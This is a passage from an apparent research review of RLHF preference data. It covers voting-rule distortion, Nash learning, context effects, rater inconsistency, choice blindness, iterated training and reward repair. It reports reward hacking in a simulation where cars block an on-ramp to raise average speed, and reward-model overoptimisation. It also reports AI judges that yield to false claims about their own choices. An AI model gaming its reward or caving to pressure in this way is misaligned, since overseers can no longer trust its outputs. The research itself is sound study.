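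As β rises, the group of liver lovers can shrink in proportion to e^−β and still put liver ahead, so liver's average utility shrinks just as fast. In the proof, soup's value to the majority is 1/β, which falls much more slowly, so the ratio of soup's value to liver's grows roughly like e^β/β. With the proof's group sizes, the ratio is about 220 when β is 10. But at that β, a person would pick the worst response over the best only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and real raters are surely less consistent.

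The mismatch itself is more plausible. Many datasets contain responses written by other models, so many of the candidates can be answers that the model in training rarely gives. But in the simplest version of RLHF, the candidates come from the reference policy, so μ and the reference policy are the same. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how large the distortion can be in that case, only that it can be at least as large as in the table's first column, where the model is free to move away from the reference policy.

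The theoretical results are worse when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. One response may then be compared with a different mix of alternatives than another is, and the scores no longer have to follow any common Borda order. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing pairs, the distortion of standard RLHF has no upper limit at any given β. They worry about Chatbot Arena because it fits the same kind of scores and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

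Negatively correlated sampling, which helped Zhang and colleagues' models learn values they would otherwise have missed, also produces dependent candidates, as does NVIDIA's practice of always pairing responses from different models. The proof concerns the worst possible pairing, and nobody has shown that either practice comes close to it. But widening the candidate set also changes which responses are compared with each other, and when people's preferences are divided, that can change the order of the scores.

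### What Nash learning repairs

Nash learning from human feedback uses the win rate for each pair of responses instead of a single score per response. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, a randomly chosen person picks one of the two, and the winning policy gains a point from the loser. The method looks for a policy that no rival can beat on average. Any limit on KL divergence also applies to the rivals.

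Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without such a limit, this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the rule always picks it. In the colour example, that response is blue, however often green appears among the candidates. The researchers trained another copy of Gemma with a method from this family, and it almost always said blue whether or not the data included green. When preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time.

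The method doesn't score individual responses, so it avoids the problem of scores that depend on a response's opponents. If the developer shows one pair ten times as often as another, the estimate of the first pair's win rate becomes more precise, but the estimate for the second pair doesn't become biased. Near-duplicates are also less of a problem, since several versions of an answer split the probability that a single version would have had.

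Nash learning also achieves the lowest possible distortion, and the proof is short. Let V be the average utility of the policy it finds and V* that of the best policy allowed. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the best one. For a person who values one response at u and another at v, the Bradley–Terry curve satisfies

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

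because the curve has its steepest slope, 1/4, at zero and flattens out from there. Averaging over people and responses gives 0 ≤ V/4 − ℓV*, so V*/V can be at most 1/(4ℓ). When β is 4.6, ℓ is 0.107 and the ratio is 2.34. The proof for standard RLHF without a KL limit has to use the inequality twice, and its upper bound of 5.5 is the square of 2.34.

A policy with the best possible worst case can still leave many people dissatisfied. The two people who rank blue last would get blue every time. Nash learning has no more information about how strongly people feel than any other method, so it would also give all the probability to a policy that wins 51% of comparisons against every alternative, even if the other 49% disliked it intensely.

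Brodkey and colleagues try to reduce this problem by giving different groups of users different responses. If half the users value only the first of two responses and half only the second, any single policy yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group the response it values yields 1. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person and to measure how satisfied people would be. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but four coffees are a much simpler set of options than everything a language model could write. The method works only if the developer can tell which groups a user belongs to.

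Nash learning still needs people to compare the responses that matter. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every response has some chance of appearing as a candidate, and its margin of error grows as the rarest response becomes rarer. With one comparison per person, if that response's share of candidates falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the same margin of error takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons, because two rare responses are hardly ever compared with each other. If the model never writes a religious condolence, that response has no win rate, and the developer must again rely on generalisation from other responses.

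The guarantee also compares the trained model only with policies within the KL limit of the reference policy, so it doesn't cover a condolence outside that range. And it assumes that each person's utilities stay the same whatever responses she has been shown.

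## Do the options shown shape the preferences people report?

So far, a limited candidate set has only hidden preferences people already had. The grieving believer wants a prayer before she reads anything, and she would pick a religious reply if the set included one. But people can also form a preference while they read. A man who has never considered whether a chatbot's condolences should ask about the person who died might see one reply that asks and one that doesn't, find the question touching and pick that reply. If he had first read a reply with five questions, he might have found any question intrusive.

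His choice expresses a constructed preference, one formed while answering and not retrieved from a settled view. Showing the believer more options helps a developer find out what she wanted all along. Showing the man more options can change what he wants, at least for the moment. (People's wants also adapt to their circumstances over many years, but here the change takes seconds.)

### How a third reply changes a choice between two

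Suppose a rater judges replies by warmth and practical help, each scored out of 100. Reply A scores 60 for warmth and 40 for practical help, reply B scores 40 and 60, and the rater picks each half the time. Researchers in psychology and marketing have described three context effects, in which a third option changes how often people pick one of the first two over the other.

In the attraction effect, an option added to A and B is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, which makes A look better. In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme, which makes A the middle option. In the similarity effect, the added option is similar to A and about as good, so it takes choices mostly from A. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each effect as a bonus or penalty to an option's score that depends on the other options available.

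| Third reply | Warmth, practical help | A | B | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Worse than A on both (attraction) | 55, 35 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| Extreme (compromise) | 80, 20 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| A in other words (similarity) | 60, 40 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

These shares are invented to show the direction of each effect. They come from the usual choice formula with β = 1. A gets a bonus of 0.5 in the second and third rows, and A and its near-copy each get a penalty of 0.69 in the last row. The worse reply scores −3 and the extreme one −1. Without the bonuses and penalties, A and B would have equal shares in every row, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

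Adding a candidate similar to A helps A in the row where the new candidate is plainly worse, but hurts A in the row where it is about as good. A developer therefore can't correct for similar candidates with one simple rule.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that such shifts can appear in pooled data even if nobody's preferences depend on the set, as in the pet example, where "feline" split the cat lovers' choices. In a context effect within one person, the set changes how much that person cares about each quality. Their example is a diner who cares about fast service when all the options are cheap and about the wine list when they are all expensive. With the weights they suggest, the diner would put a burger bar 6 points ahead of a steakhouse if she judged both as she judges cheap options, and 2 points behind it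 if she judged both as she judges expensive ones.

Tomlinson and Benson found patterns like this in existing data. People shown hotels with more stars tended to pick more expensive ones, and people offered more oily sushi seemed more averse to oiliness. They caution that these are correlations. A booking site may show better hotels to customers already willing to pay more. Stronger evidence would come from randomly varying the options the same person sees.

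These effects require a third reply, so they can't occur when people see only two. They can occur with larger sets, including those deliberately varied to help reveal hidden preferences. In the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for instance, the balanced reply fell between a traditional one and a secular one, so some people may have chosen it because of the compromise effect.

When people compare two responses, each response is part of the context in which they judge the other, so even a pairwise comparison isn't neutral. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes neural networks that score an option together with its rivals. In a made-up example, the network chooses *a* over *b* when the third option is *c*, but *b* over *a* when the third option is *d*. A reward model of this kind might predict raters' choices better, but the developer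 would still have to decide which set of options should provide the ranking used for training.

### Different questions, different preferences

Preferences sometimes change with the question, even when the options stay the same. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people may choose one gamble over another and then bid more for the one they turned down. Suppose one gamble pays £10 nine times in ten and the other pays £90 one time in ten, so both are worth £9 on average. A woman picks the first because she will probably win. When she has to name a price, she thinks first about the size of the prize and offers £8 for the first gamble and £15 for the second, so no single ranking of the gambles fits both answers.

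Comparison data doesn't show how strongly people feel, and one remedy is to ask them for numerical ratings. Such preference reversals complicate this remedy, because the ratings could put two responses in the opposite order from the comparisons rather than measure the same preference more finely.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this research to question whether ratings of AI systems reflect real preferences at all. They cite Slovic's 1995 argument that people build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. The political scientist John Zaller similarly described people as holding many considerations about a political topic and answering from the few that come to mind. A change of wording can bring different considerations to mind, which may be why people react differently to a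 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

People also answer questions on which they have no view. Philip Converse, another political scientist, found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and explain them partly by people's wish to be cooperative or not to look ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results a great deal. A rater who must pick a reply before continuing is under similar pressure to answer without having a preference.

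Giving an opinion about public policy is very different from comparing two replies, though. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task. They expect the problem to arise mainly in ratings that involve values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### Testing whether raters are consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and propose treating each differently. Their examples come from PRISM, whose participants scored replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes rated the same reply more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart.

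| Kind of rating | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in answer to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or count for less |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
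| Genuine preference, not fully settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four tests to tell the kinds apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or check whether a person's answers to related items fit together. None of these tests detects a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Her answers would be stable and reflect a real preference, but not the one the developer wanted to measure.

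The classification of the 44 cases depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They asked whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting, so their finding that every inconsistency on greetings was a non-attitude adds little. The person who gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 may also have been unsure how to use the scale. Someone can think a greeting is fine every time without knowing whether "fine" means 50 or 100, and this confusion wouldn't arise in comparing two replies.

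It is unclear how often people rate inconsistently. When the same person scored two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better than the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The share was 5% for a pair of innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Those prompts differed slightly in meaning, since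 one was about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other about maximizing power output, and a rater might see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering.

Such swings don't always change the average rating. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were nearly the same (48.2 and 49.3) because the swings cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would solve the problem of individual swings that cancel out, but it would not remove a shift in the average.

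### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

According to the study's summary, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. But in the detailed results, the 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

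The reversed verdicts come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everybody, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If that figure combines them, the data must contain about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent raters would have changed the verdict on about 11% of them. Small panels also disagree by chance about borderline prompts, and the study does not report how often two panels from the same pool would differ.

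The measure of inconsistency raises a further doubt because it compares a person's ratings of different prompts rather than her answers to the same prompt. It divides the variance of her ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected if the prompts were picked at random from everything she rated. She can therefore look inconsistent for rating a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90, even if both ratings are firm. Rating everything on the theme near 100 would leave little room for variation and make her look consistent, which could partly explain why the consistent raters also seemed stricter (the correlation was −0.65).

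The simulation shows that a developer's choice of raters can change which prompts count as harmful. It is weaker evidence that the raters who remained after filtering had real preferences and the others didn't. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency, and would call for better quality control rather than a new theory of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. Age, education, politics and several psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

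### Defending a choice you didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu secretly swapped in the reply they had rejected.

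In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), people gave a reason without saying that anything was wrong. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, perhaps because they already held firmer views.

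One of Wu's participants preferred a reply linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed her a reply that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. She praised its "specific and accurate information".

Such cases were a minority. AI raters compared each written reason with both replies, and Wu checked their classifications. Of the 182 reasons that people gave without objecting, 42 matched the swapped reply and 69, more than a third, matched the reply the person had really chosen. The other 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". The 91% figure may also include people who noticed the swap but blamed a fault in the website or didn't want to complain. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

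A person who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference when she chose. Her failure shows only that she didn't check the reply on the screen against a clear memory of her choice. Wu's participants had read up to 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts, and the justification page showed them only one reply. The experiment also doesn't mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because an ordinary rating interface records the click and doesn't swap anything afterwards.

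The results cast doubt on the reasons people write for their choices, since a person can sincerely explain a choice she never made. They also suggest that believing you made a choice can shape what you want next. Wu cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to favour it in later choices. In other studies Wu cites, researchers secretly reversed people's answers about politics, and this shifted how those people intended to vote.

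Testing whether Wu's raters had stable preferences would require showing them the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This hints that their preferences may not have been stable, but many of the pairs may have been close, or people may have wanted different things.

AI judges have this problem too. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six went along with it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead told the models that the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

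### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

If some raters choose without a real preference, part of the training data is noise. To test how much this noise matters, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, reversed some of the labels at random and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The raters in the swap experiment had no part in this, so the error rates are not estimates of how often people err.

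Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on comparisons with unaltered labels by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this pattern. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.39 points. If 30% of labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.49. A still ranks first, so accuracy drops little. Random errors act much like a lower choice sharpness, β, and erase the ranking only when they affect 50% of labels. But the smaller gap still weakens the effect of tuning at a given λ.

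When half the labels were reversed, the data contained no information about preferences, and choosing the reply the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than choosing at random. The reward model still produced scores, which tended to rise with the length of the reply.

Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in close comparisons. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that this makes constructed preferences dangerous, because people are likely to waver most on close calls. But a rater who wavers picks each reply about half the time, which is much less harmful than reversing every close call, as Wu did.

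### When a wavering choice is still a preference

People can firmly prefer one reply to another without having a prior opinion about the topic. Someone who has never heard of geocaching can reliably prefer a correct explanation of its rules to a wrong one, because she already cares about accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons have a clearly better answer and that people's choices in these cases probably reflect stable preferences.

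They also accept that a less reliable choice can carry information. If a rater picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A that can be reasonable to train on. In the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points between the replies' scores. This can all be true even if she had no preference before she read the replies.

Strict consistency tests would throw out many people with weak preferences. If a rater picks the answer she prefers 75% of the time and each choice is independent, she gives the same answer twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Over 20 repeated comparisons, she would match her earlier answers about 12 or 13 times. A person choosing by coin toss would match at least 12 times in a quarter of such tests. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who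 answers very erratically but not to distinguish a weak preference from none. Pooling repeats across many raters would show how noisy the data is overall, and repeating 5% of a $5,000 batch of ratings would add only $250.

What we can learn from a 75% preference also depends on which contexts were averaged. A rater's answer may vary because she sometimes thinks first about kindness and sometimes about usefulness, in which case the average reflects two things she cares about. But if it varies because she tends to pick whichever reply is on the left, we learn nothing about the replies from that variation. Developers can balance out the effect of position by showing each reply on the left half the time.

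The four tests vary the timing, wording, order and topic of the questions, but not the other replies on offer, so averaging their results can't account for sets of replies that raters never see. The man who liked being asked about his loss could pass all four tests and still have chosen differently if another reply had been included. To find out, a developer would have to show him the same two condolences again with a different third one.

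## Does rating each new version of the model solve the problem?

In iterated RLHF, a developer tunes a model on one batch of ratings, draws new responses from the tuned model, has people rate them, refits the reward model and tunes again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the method to work at Anthropic in 2022, where reward models had been trained on too few high-scoring responses to evaluate them reliably.

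On-policy feedback is good at correcting errors on responses the model has begun to produce. Suppose the reward model overrates a condolence full of clichés, and tuning makes the model write it 10% of the time. In the next round, 19% of pairs of responses will include it, raters will reject it, and its score will fall. Underrating is harder to correct. If the reward model underrates a religious condolence, tuning makes that reply rarer, so raters get fewer chances to correct the score.

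### Fresh responses or a fixed set

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that training on fresh responses from the current model helps. Song and colleagues describe two studies from that year. In one, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online training and concluded that sampling from the current model was essential. In the other, Tajwar and colleagues recommended combining this sampling with a training method that, like DPO, contrasts chosen and rejected responses. Researchers have since studied why fresh responses help and whether they always do.

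Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for three rounds, drawing two new responses to each prompt from the current model each round. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 32.0% to 45.4%. Training for three passes over a fixed set of responses instead raised the win rate to 41.3%. The model trained on new responses had reached only 39.8% after its first round, so its advantage came from the later rounds.

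A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows how well each method learns from consistent labels, not from people's ratings. In a similar test on summarisation, training on five rounds of fresh responses worked better than training five times on the responses from the first round. But the model trained on fresh responses had received five times as many labels, which could explain part of the gain.

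Kim, Yun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the advantage. The first batch of ratings moves the model closer to the target, the best model under the KL penalty. The model's next responses then resemble the target's more closely, so ratings of them are more informative. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε is

fixed responses: C/ε²

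fresh responses: the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

C measures how poorly the original model's responses cover the target's, and R limits how far the target can be from the original model. If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, the first formula gives a million comparisons and the second about 46,000.

C appears in both formulas because the first batch always comes from the original model. That batch has to be large enough to teach the model something about the target before later rounds can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

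Training a model on its own fresh responses does not always work better than training it on a static dataset. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for one round on either the models' own responses or a static public dataset. The same automatic judge labelled both. The table shows the models' length-adjusted win rates.

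| Model | Before training | After static data | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Training on a model's own responses improved Llama-3 three times as much as training on static ones, but it improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 worse. The order of training also mattered. Zephyr reached 33.3% after training on static data and then on its own responses, compared with 23.8% after two rounds of static data.

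Sun and colleagues infer that models need varied responses early in training and high-quality ones later. They developed this idea to explain these results, though they also report support for it from two other models. The idea fits the theory above, since a weak model may produce few responses worth choosing.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop prevents overoptimisation. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the pairs to train a much smaller one. After the first round, tuning the language model too far drove its true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original language model.

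The gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every design the researchers tried. Training the reward model on all the ratings collected worked better than using only the newest ones. Continuing to train the latest language model was risky because its outputs became less varied, and after it overoptimised in the second round, its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

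### How a minority preference disappears

Even with an accurate reward model, repeated rounds of rating and training can remove a response that many people want. Suppose a model writes a religious condolence 2% of the time and a secular one otherwise. If it draws responses independently, about 7.8% of sets of four (1 − 0.98⁴) include a religious one.

In direct comparisons, 40% of raters prefer the religious reply. If all the secular replies are equally good and choice sharpness β is 1, the religious reply scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points lower than they do. The developer then tunes the model to the optimum for λ = 0.1. This multiplies the odds of a religious reply by exp(−0.405/0.1) = 0.017, so religious replies fall from 2% of the model's output to 0.035%. In the next round, only about one set in 700 includes a religious reply.

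The reward model is accurate here, and the trained model maximises exactly what the developer asked it to, but 40% of raters now almost never see the kind of reply they prefer. Out of 10,000 sets, 776 included a religious reply in the first round and about 14 would in the second, so the new ratings would hardly reveal whether the first estimate had been wrong or opinions had since changed. This is another reason to keep the old ratings.

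What happens in the second round depends on which model the developer uses as the reference policy.

| Stage | Religious share of replies | Sets of four that include one |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2% | 7.8% |
| After round 1 | 0.035% | 0.14% |
| After round 2, with the original reference policy | 0.035% | 0.14% |
| After round 2, with the round 1 model as reference policy | 0.0006% | 0.0025% |

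With the original reference policy, the loss is reversible. If 60% of raters came to prefer the religious reply and the reward model learned this, the trained model would write it 54% of the time. With the latest model as the reference policy, each round multiplies the odds of the religious reply by 0.017 again. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that K such rounds have the same effect as one round with λ divided by K, so the model eventually gives only the highest-scoring response.

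One test of rating each new version of the model used REBEL, a training method that uses the latest model as its reference policy. The model's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. In a version that subtracted what earlier rounds had taught the model, the win rate rose to 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences are small, and win rates don't measure how varied the responses are.

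The worked example probably exaggerates how fast a response disappears, because real training usually stops short of the best solution. With λ = 1, the religious share would fall only to 1.3%, and 5% of sets would still include a religious reply. Ratings of religious language in replies to other prompts could also raise or lower the religious share.

### Evidence that training narrows outputs

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu which found that a model's answers stay varied after it learns from examples but become more alike after DPO, a form of preference training. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning. Less variety is no loss when a question has one correct answer, so this result is weak evidence about condolences. The same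 paper cites research suggesting that originality depends more on the prompt than on the model.

Raters may cause some of the narrowing themselves. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes work from 2025 that traces it partly to typicality bias, people's tendency to favour familiar text. Even a small bias could have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the model writes one of them 80% of the time, and that reply's familiarity adds 0.1 to its score. With λ = 0.1, tuning raises its share to 92%. A second round raises it to 97% if the newly tuned model becomes the reference policy. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether people liked the reply for its content or because they had read many like it.

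AI judges also favour text they find easy to predict, and they now supply many of the labels in iterated training. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that training after the initial text-prediction stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. This later training may therefore add little to the narrowing beyond what the judge's existing bias contributes.

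Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, followed two iterative methods over four rounds. They used GPT-4o to identify the most prominent qualities of each response from a list of 25, such as clarity or conciseness. With both methods, the mix of qualities moved further and further from its starting point. Average response length also rose, from 901 characters before preference training to 1,709 with one method and 2,412 with the other. These results show that the mix drifted, but not that it narrowed, since a mix can change without becoming less varied.

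To prevent the drift, the researchers estimated which qualities had determined the original human ratings and kept their proportions fixed in later rounds. They then wrote the chosen qualities into instructions for the model. Giving the two responses in a pair different instructions raised the win rate from 10.8% to 12.3%, and making the instructions gradually more alike over the rounds raised it to 15.2%. The responses averaged only 1,187 characters.

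This method keeps the mix of qualities in the first set of ratings, including any gaps. The list of qualities covers style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness, so it has no category for whether a condolence is religious.

### Comparing the model with a reference policy

In ordinary on-policy feedback, both responses in a pair come from the current model. Preference-based reward repair instead compares the trained system's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy that people consider safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents this method for control tasks where a person can write a rough reward function but a system can exploit its flaws. In one of the paper's simulations, the rough reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is average speed on a highway, and the cars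 learn to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge.

The developer begins by training a policy on the rough reward. People then compare examples of its behaviour with examples from the reference policy, which in the traffic task imitates a few human drivers. From these comparisons, a network learns a correction g, and the repaired reward is

r_repaired = r_rough + g

The developer retrains the policy on the repaired reward, collects new comparisons with the reference policy and updates the correction again.

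Training the correction minimises the sum of three penalties. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for failing to predict people's choices. The second penalises any correction to either behaviour in a pair that the rough reward already ranks correctly. The third penalises corrections to the preferred behaviour in a pair that the rough reward ranks wrongly, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the score of the other behaviour.

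Suppose the rough reward gives blocking the ramp 10 points and ordinary driving 7, but people prefer ordinary driving. Cutting blocking to 6 or raising ordinary driving to 11 would correct the order, but the second fix would also give the reference policy's mediocre habits a very high reward. The researchers saw this kind of error when they used only the first penalty. They reduce the weights of the other two penalties over time so that the correction can still change if the rough reward is wrong in some other way.

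Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and a simple game about watering tomatoes. After two updates, it beat every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. By the end of training, it matched or beat all of them in every task, even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

One alternative also learned a correction to the rough reward, but it compared two behaviours from the current policy each time. Even with the same three penalties, it needed more comparisons in every task except traffic, which suggests that comparing against outside behaviour was useful in itself. However, a program generated all the preferences from the true reward, and each result averages only three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

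The researchers prove that the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy if there are unlimited comparisons and people make no mistakes. The proof also requires that people judge each behaviour by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a strong assumption for their experiments.

They did not test the method on language models, but the grief example suggests how the comparison might help. After the first round of tuning, a pair of replies from the current model includes a religious one only 0.07% of the time. Pairing a reply from the current model with one from the original model raises this to 2%, nearly 30 times as often. This increase still depends on the original model sometimes writing religious replies.

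### Deliberate exploration

Some methods encourage a model to try responses whose value is uncertain. One of them, called optimism, adds a bonus to each response's score based on the score's margin of error. If the religious condolence scores −0.4 with a margin of 1, and a secular one scores 0 with a margin of 0.1, adding the margins gives 0.6 and 0.1. Training would then favour the religious condolence until enough people had rated it to shrink its margin.

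This depends on knowing each score's margin of error, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that methods using rough estimates of uncertainty have improved language models only modestly. Kim, Yun and colleagues add that many exploration methods require training objectives too complex to be practical.

A simpler proposed method takes half of the candidates from the current model and half from a fixed mix that the developer works out before training. The developer chooses the mix that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. In theory, two rounds of ratings are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on how rarely the original model writes the best response.

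The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. It covers religious content only if that is one of the features, in which case the fixed mix will include responses that vary in it, however rarely the model writes them. The developer also has to compute the mix over every possible response to every prompt, which would be impossible to do exactly for long text, and then obtain the responses in it.

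Methods that can only sample from the model face a harder limit. Kim, Yun and colleagues cite proofs by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that, in the worst case, such a method needs roughly C samples, even if it collects new ratings along the way. The proofs use a model that has two possible responses and rarely gives the better one. An uncertainty bonus can favour a response only after the system has sampled it or generalised to it from similar ones. Negatively correlated sampling can add only responses that the model writes when asked.

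### When new ratings come from changed raters

Iterated training assumes that people want the same things in every round. After a year of reading only secular condolences from a chatbot, people might start to find a religious one out of place. If the share who prefer the religious reply falls from 40% to 30%, the score gap grows from 0.405 to 0.847. The new ratings would record this change accurately, and the developer would see a model that suits its users better than before, but part of the improvement would come from users adapting to the model.

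This is possible, but the experiments above haven't shown it. Kim, Yun and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wolf and colleagues all used fixed AI judges, which could not be influenced by the responses they read. The choice-blindness studies that Wu cites suggest that a single experience can shift later choices, but they didn't follow people who used a chatbot for months.

Ordinary on-policy feedback can't separate a change in the raters from a change in the model, because people rate different responses in every round. A developer could look for a change in the raters by randomly giving some users a version that writes more varied condolences, then asking both groups to rate the same set of replies a few months later.

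## How can people express preferences the model's outputs do not offer?

Even if a developer collects new ratings often, people still choose among replies that some version of the model wrote. A believer who wants a prayer but is shown two condolences without one could reject both, rewrite one, explain what is missing, or answer a question about what she wants. Some of these take seconds and others half an hour, and the developer has to turn each kind of response into a form the model can learn from.

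### Rejecting everything, or giving a grade

A "neither" button lets raters reject all the replies they are shown with one click. Developers often discard these clicks, but Rho and Lee train on them to set a zero point for the scores, the level at which a reply becomes acceptable. Comparisons alone can't set this point because they only rank replies against each other. When a rater rejects a set, training lowers the score of every reply in it. The standard for an acceptable reply can differ between prompts, since people may forgive a small mistake in a poem but not in a factual answer.

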